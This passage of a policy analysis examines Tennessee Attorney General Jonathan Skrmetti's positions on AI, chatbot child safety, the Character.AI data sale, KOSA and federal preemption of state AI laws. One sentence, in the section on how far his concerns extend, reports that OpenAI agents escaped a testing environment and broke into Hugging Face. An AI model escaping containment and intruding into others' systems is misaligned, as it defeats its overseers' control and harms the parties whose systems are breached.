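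Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, and OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls, in August 2026. Both companies had already faced private lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much the August letter contributed to these changes.

### Older laws applied to software

The states suing OpenAI are relying on consumer protection law, and Skrmetti has used the same kind of law against another technology company. In December 2025 he sued Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. He alleges in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Tennessee Files Lawsuit Against Roblox Over Child Safety Misrepresentations* (2025) that the company cut back on child safety while claiming that safety was its top priority. In September 2026 a Tennessee court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Tennessee Attorney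 General's Office. He could bring much the same claim against a chatbot company that made similar promises, although the Roblox case is not about AI.

Skrmetti told Steptoe that his office would have struggled to bring the Roblox case without an outside law firm. Such limits may help explain why Tennessee has stayed out of the chatbot suits. Even with every state law intact, he can pursue only a few large technology companies at once.

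In antitrust, his main example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Price fixing normally requires competitors to agree. State attorneys general and the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software let landlords coordinate rents without communicating directly. Skrmetti argues that landlords pooled their supply and pricing information through an algorithm, and that it should not matter that they did this through software instead of meeting to fix a price. He said that if they had done it in a hotel room with a whiteboard, "the FBI would've kicked the door in". He is making a similar argument in the Agri Stats case.

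RealPage shows why the wording of a federal ban matters to him. Its program, which recommends rents, fits the moratorium's definition of an "automated decision system", so the company could have raised the kind of defence he warned about at the June 2025 press conference.

His most recent action on an AI company was in federal bankruptcy court. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a group of states told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The states had not yet opposed a sale but reserved the right to object later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) names users' privacy as a serious concern. Skrmetti announced his involvement on 22 October.

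Forty-two attorneys general formally objected on 24 November to Character.AI's plan to auction its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) includes Tennessee among the objectors. The attorneys general said that some of the chats were sexually explicit and that in others users had confided in chatbots posing as therapists or doctors. They also quoted the privacy policy, in which the company told users that it did not sell personal information, according to *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The only bidder the company had disclosed was set up a day before it was picked, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

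The auction was set for 1 December. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, complained that the company was offering children's sensitive conversations to the highest bidder "without instituting meaningful safeguards", as Giella reports. He said the states were urging the court to change the terms of the auction.

The promise not to sell data would also matter if the company had sold books, though the stakes are higher here because people tell chatbots things they would never tell a bookseller. This part of the objection does not depend on an AI statute, so a ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably not have affected it.

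### How far his concerns extend

Skrmetti emphasizes children in almost everything he says about AI. He worries about sexual content and about how chatbots adapt to their users. *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Warns of AI Risks to Children* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a press release about his appearance on the RegulatingAI podcast, describes his concern that chatbots can respond to a child's emotions and vulnerabilities in a feedback loop that nobody understands well. He cited cases in which chatbots allegedly reinforced thoughts of self-harm or violence.

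He has a similar worry about adults. On the podcast he said one of the biggest challenges ahead is "emotional AI", which uses people's histories, behaviour and facial expressions to influence what they feel and decide. He thinks this could affect democratic processes as well as what people buy. He told Steptoe that technology companies have enough data and expertise to "exploit the architecture of our brains". None of Tennessee's AI laws described above deals with this. A ban on deception might cover a chatbot that lies to a customer, but it fits less well when the chatbot says nothing false and has only detected when the customer is lonely. He would have the most use for a new law here, so a ban on state AI laws would constrain him most in this area.

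Skrmetti's own remarks on AI focus less on fraud than the joint letters do. The example he gave Steptoe, of salesmen who frighten elderly people into financing expensive water systems, doesn't require AI. He says more about market power. He accepts that building the most advanced models costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and concludes that regulators have to watch those companies more closely. He also says that disliking a big company is not a good enough reason to sue it.

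According to the podcast's press release, Skrmetti sees promise in AI tutors and even therapeutic chatbots, rejects blanket restrictions, and would rather hold companies responsible for harm than tell them how to build their systems.

Skrmetti does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. He has said that AI could affect human society for centuries, but he was talking about competition between countries. The similar line in the August letter is about the companies' choices and the children who will live with those choices.

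Other attorneys general have gone further. In a September 2026 letter, 26 of them asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to prevent "harmful superintelligence", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They also asked Congress not to preempt state laws. Tennessee did not sign the letter, but that doesn't prove Skrmetti dismisses these risks. He may have disagreed with some of the other demands or had no time for it.

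The AI harms Skrmetti has named affect which kinds of preemption he has most reason to fight. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on developing AI models, which are the laws a state would most likely use against catastrophic risks. Under that bill, he could still act against nearly all the harms he has named.

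## His case for state authority, premise by premise

Skrmetti has made his case for state power over AI mostly in brief interview remarks, which together form a fairly simple argument. He argues that Congress is too slow to regulate AI, so suspending state enforcement would leave a regulatory gap. Social media companies have shown that they will not restrain themselves, and states can both test rules and check concentrated power. States should therefore keep their authority at least until a federal regime exists.

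### Congress is too slow

"Technology moves fast and Congress moves slow," Skrmetti told The Washington Stand in June 2025. He had no confidence that the federal government could regulate quickly enough to protect people from harms he thought were already obvious.

A supporter of the moratorium could reply that Congress is slow partly because the states are active. As long as Tennessee and California pass AI laws, members of Congress can avoid a difficult subject. If those laws were suspended, voters who wanted protection would have to turn to Congress.

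But a moratorium would also take pressure off Congress. AI companies want a federal law largely because they dislike following many state ones, and a ten-year ban would free them from state laws without requiring them to accept any federal rules in return. A shorter pause, like the three years in the draft Great American AI Act, would be a better way to force a decision. Ten years is a very long time in this field. One opponent quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years.

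The slow progress of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill to protect minors on social media and gaming platforms, supports Skrmetti's pessimism. Attorneys general were already writing to Congress about an earlier version in November 2024, according to JD Supra's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. The current Senate bill has dozens of co-sponsors from both parties. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), and in November the attorneys general were still asking Congress to pass it. If Congress takes this long over a bill with this much support, it will probably take longer over AI.

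Skrmetti's warning about clumsy attempts to catch up with technology also applies to state legislatures, which can act quickly and still get it wrong.

### Removing the states leaves a vacuum

Skrmetti said in the same interview that the moratorium would leave "a vacuum that a few giant Big Tech companies can fill". He had gone further a month earlier in a press release from his office, saying that ending state oversight "guarantees Americans will suffer repeated violations of their privacy, consumer protection, and antitrust laws".

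Most of the laws he had in mind would probably have survived, because the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. He conceded in June that the states would have an argument under that exception. The word "guarantees" is therefore too strong, though more so for some of these laws than for others.

His argument is weakest for antitrust, since the US Justice Department was suing the rent software company RealPage under federal law. Ordinary bans on deception would probably have survived the moratorium as well. His argument is stronger for privacy. *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists the automated-decision provisions of state privacy laws among the rules the moratorium would have suspended. The United States has no general federal privacy law to replace them.

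A better argument for Skrmetti is that federal law doesn't help much when federal agencies fail to enforce it. He told Steptoe that changes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had left a significant gap in enforcement, but that filling it was not a high priority for Tennessee. His antitrust example is stronger. When the Justice Department settled its part of the case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster, Tennessee and other states continued through trial. He says in PYMNTS's *States Put Big Tech's AI Advantage Under New Scrutiny* that he doubts the case would have ended the same way without them.

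A federal law can also delay a state's enforcement even when the state is legally right. Kalshi, a company that offers sports bets online without a Tennessee licence, argued that federal commodities law exempted it from the state's rules. A court order stopped Tennessee from enforcing those rules against Kalshi until a federal appeals court sided with the state in September 2026, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office. An AI company could have made a similar argument using the moratorium's muddled exceptions. "Vacuum" is an exaggeration, but the moratorium would have delayed Skrmetti's enforcement, weakened his threats of legal action and left a real gap wherever only an AI-specific or privacy rule would work.

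### The lesson of social media

Skrmetti distrusts AI companies largely because of what happened with social media. He told Steptoe that regulators "did a really poor job" with it and that the statistics on children's mental health "fall off a cliff", and he named the psychologist Jonathan Haidt as the leading voice on the subject. He sees no reason to expect better from AI.

Skrmetti's argument is mainly about how companies behave when they learn of a possible harm. It does not depend on how much of the decline in children's mental health social media caused, which researchers dispute. His office has since taken Meta to trial, accusing it of concealing harms to teenagers that its employees had seen in its research. The state told the jury that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. Meta has also agreed to a $17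 billion settlement with a group of states. It requires daily time limits, restrictions on use at night and stronger parental controls for users under 18, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress* (2026). It took a settlement of that size for Meta to adopt time limits for children, which is good evidence for Skrmetti's view.

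The comparison with social media offers less support for his remedy. No federal moratorium restricted the states while social media grew, and by his own account governments still acted too late. Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta accused the company of hiding what it knew, a kind of claim that the proposed AI moratorium would probably still have allowed. So the history of social media is a better reason to distrust the companies than to think states need AI-specific laws.

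Skrmetti argues that governments should learn to act sooner. He said in 2025 that more agile regulators could have prevented some of the harm to children. He also thinks AI is more dangerous to children than social media because a chatbot adapts to each child. "The risk is very personalized and individualized," he said on the RegulatingAI podcast in June 2026, according to EIN Presswire. If he is right, waiting ten years would do more harm with AI than it did with social media.

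But he also thinks AI has far more to offer than social media did, which makes bad regulation more harmful too. He told Steptoe that regulators should draw a few bright lines and otherwise stay out of the way. His argument therefore supports letting states act early only against specific harms.

### Fifty laboratories in one market

Skrmetti told The Washington Stand that the states are "50 laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. The idea is that one state can try a policy while the others watch. He also sees the states as a check on the power of the federal government and large companies. He told PYMNTS in the interview about antitrust that federalism means not having to worry about "all our eggs being in one basket".

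AI companies sell the same products across the country, which makes the states poor places to test AI policy. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, objects in *Who Regulates AI* that differing state laws could fragment the national market. The firm wants states to police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the national market to Congress.

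Skrmetti himself has supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. When Steptoe asked how companies should handle differing state rules, he said that "the most aggressive or least reasonable states" usually drive what companies do, and that states that demand less are usually happy to go along. But if a company adopts California's rule everywhere, nobody can compare California's results with Tennessee's, and Tennesseans live under a rule written by legislators they did not elect. Skrmetti seems less concerned about this than one might expect of a Republican attorney general.

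One reply is that companies often follow the strictest rule everywhere because it is cheaper than running several versions of a product, and they could choose otherwise. Another is that courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily. These replies are convincing enough for a rule against sexual chatbots for children, which most states would welcome. They are much less convincing for rules on how companies train a model, since a company can hardly train a separate one for each state.

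Advocates of preemption also have a point about cost, because a small company may not be able to hire lawyers to follow fifty legislatures as a large one can. Skrmetti advises companies to approach attorneys general early and explain how they are complying. The advice is sensible, but it suits firms that can afford to send people to the attorneys general's meetings, where he says the lobbying sometimes gets annoying. According to PYMNTS, he also accepts that long uncertainty about what companies are allowed to do could discourage investment.

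The scale of the problem is harder to judge. Andreessen Horowitz counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in one year, but most bills never become law. In June 2025, The Washington Stand reported that 26 states had about 75 laws limiting AI.

Skrmetti also takes competition with China seriously. He said in 2025 that he did not want lawsuits or legislation to "kneecap the American industry", and at the Senate Commerce Committee press conference that he wanted America to be "AI dominant". If state rules slowed the training of the most advanced models, the country could lose some of its lead, and no single state would have much reason to consider that loss. But a ban on sexual chatbots for children or on AI clones of singers would hardly slow research. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to limit state laws on how companies develop models, but a poor reason to suspend nearly all state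 AI laws.

Skrmetti might not object much to the narrower kind of preemption. He prefers punishing harm to telling companies how to build their systems. Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar distinction, and would let states regulate harmful uses of AI but not the building of models.

### A policy argument, not a constitutional one

Skrmetti complains that no federal regime would replace the states, but he does not appear to have claimed that Congress has to provide one. The closest he came was in The Washington Stand, which reports his view that preemption disregards the role the founders intended for the states. At their joint press conference, Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, said explicitly that everyone recognised the federal government's ability to preempt state AI regulation, but that it shouldn't do so while there were no other federal protections.

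Riggs, who argues that a moratorium would be constitutional, gives several reasons why Congress can preempt state law without regulating. One is that federal law can create a right without a regulatory scheme. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without explaining how to make them.

Another argument is that the Supreme Court reads the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce as a limit on the states even when Congress has not used that power. The Court once struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have a certain kind of mudflap, because it burdened interstate trade too much. Riggs reasons that if courts can strike down state laws when there are no federal rules, Congress can surely override them by statute.

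He suspects the contrary idea comes from a misunderstanding of implied preemption, in which courts infer what Congress intended from how thorough the federal rules are. In a moratorium, Congress would state its intent explicitly, so courts would not have to infer it.

If this is right, Skrmetti's point about the missing federal regime is a reason for Congress to vote against a moratorium, not for a court to strike one down.

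### What kind of federal law he would accept

Skrmetti told Steptoe that ideally the whole country would have a single set of sensible rules that "everybody can agree to", with the states probably still helping to enforce them. He could still reject any particular set of rules as not sensible. His position on KOSA is a better guide to what he would accept, because there he has had to choose between actual bills.

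The Senate version, sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, would impose on platforms a "duty of care," a legal obligation to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, compulsive use and depression. It would also let states pass stronger protections. The House version, as introduced, required only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, and would have broadly preempted state law. In February 2026, Skrmetti and the attorneys general of Connecticut, Hawaii and Ohio led a coalition of 40 that backed the Senate bill and opposed the House one, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Urges Congress*.

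The House then put its version of KOSA into a larger package, the KIDS Act, which also covered AI chatbots. In May, Skrmetti's office said it had "joined" a coalition against the package (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Opposing KIDS Act*, 2026). That understates his role, because his signature on the coalition's letter (State Attorneys General, 2026) is one of four placed before the alphabetical list, where he says the leading states sign.

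In that letter, Skrmetti and 43 others opposed the KIDS Act even though it combined preemption with federal rules, including rules for chatbots, and gave state attorneys general limited power to enforce them. They objected that federal officials could displace state enforcement in every case, that the bill disavowed a duty of care, and that it had a "gaping" loophole for chat functions incidental to a platform's main purpose. They thought it "too soon to shut down the 'laboratories of democracy'".

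Skrmetti opposes both preemption that puts nothing in place of state law and preemption that replaces strong state rules with weak federal ones. That is a reasonable position, but it makes his support for uniform rules less useful to supporters of preemption, who might fairly ask how strong the federal rules would have to be before he gave up the state ones.

In June the House changed the KIDS Act to allow state laws stricter than the federal standard, then passed it 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the change, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". But Senator Maria Cantwell said the House version would still let social media companies get lawsuits against them thrown out, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

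In November 2026, Skrmetti and the same three colleagues led 45 attorneys general in again urging Congress to pass the Senate version. *Attorney General Jones Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress* (Office of the Attorney General of Virginia, 2026) describes the bill as setting minimum standards while preserving the states' authority to make and enforce their own laws. The attorneys general also argued that the Meta settlement could not protect children consistently across the industry. By then, if the House's new wording works as Pallone intended, the main difference between the bills was the duty of care. The November letter is therefore weaker evidence of Skrmetti's views on preemption than the February and May letters.

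The bill he supports is also in some tension with the ideal he described. The Senate's KOSA would set a national minimum that any state could exceed, so companies might still face fifty different laws. Perhaps he would accept a high enough federal ceiling, but his support for KOSA does not show whether he would.

Blackburn has been working with the White House on a package that would combine KOSA with a federal right to one's own voice and likeness, age verification, and preemption of state AI laws in some areas, according to Roll Call. Skrmetti would get much of what he wants for children and musicians but would have to give up some state power. He does not appear to have said whether he would accept this.

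### Colorado's law and the limits of the argument

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination is harder for a Republican from Tennessee to defend than state laws that protect children and country singers. It would require companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended unequal effects on protected groups. Many Republicans dislike the law, and the President singled it out for criticism in his executive order.

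Skrmetti's view of Colorado's law is unknown. His argument about states as laboratories and checks on power applies to that law as much as to Tennessee's, and the moratorium he fought would have suspended both. But a national employer that changed its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law might well use the new version in Tennessee too. Colorado would then be setting the rule for other states, and some of Skrmetti's Republican colleagues would surely count it among the "least reasonable" states.

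He could consistently say that Colorado may keep its law until Congress passes a better one, or that a court should settle the matter, since he told Steptoe that litigation is sometimes the most clarifying step when red and blue states make conflicting demands. Nothing he has said shows which he would choose. The example does show how much his ideal depends on a law that "everybody can agree to." Republicans and Democrats can agree on keeping sexual chatbots away from children, but a uniform federal law would also have to adopt Colorado's approach to discrimination, forbid it or leave it alone.

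Skrmetti is also unlikely to lead the opposition if the administration acts against other states' AI laws. He told Steptoe that pushing back against federal agencies had been one of his favourite parts of the job, but that Tennessee's elected officials now share many of the administration's priorities. He said limits on executive power matter whichever party holds the White House, but "it's not really viable for us to jump in" given Tennessee's position on many of the disputes. He was talking about executive power in general and did not mention the AI order. If the administration sued over one of Tennessee's own laws, however, his office would normally have to defend it.
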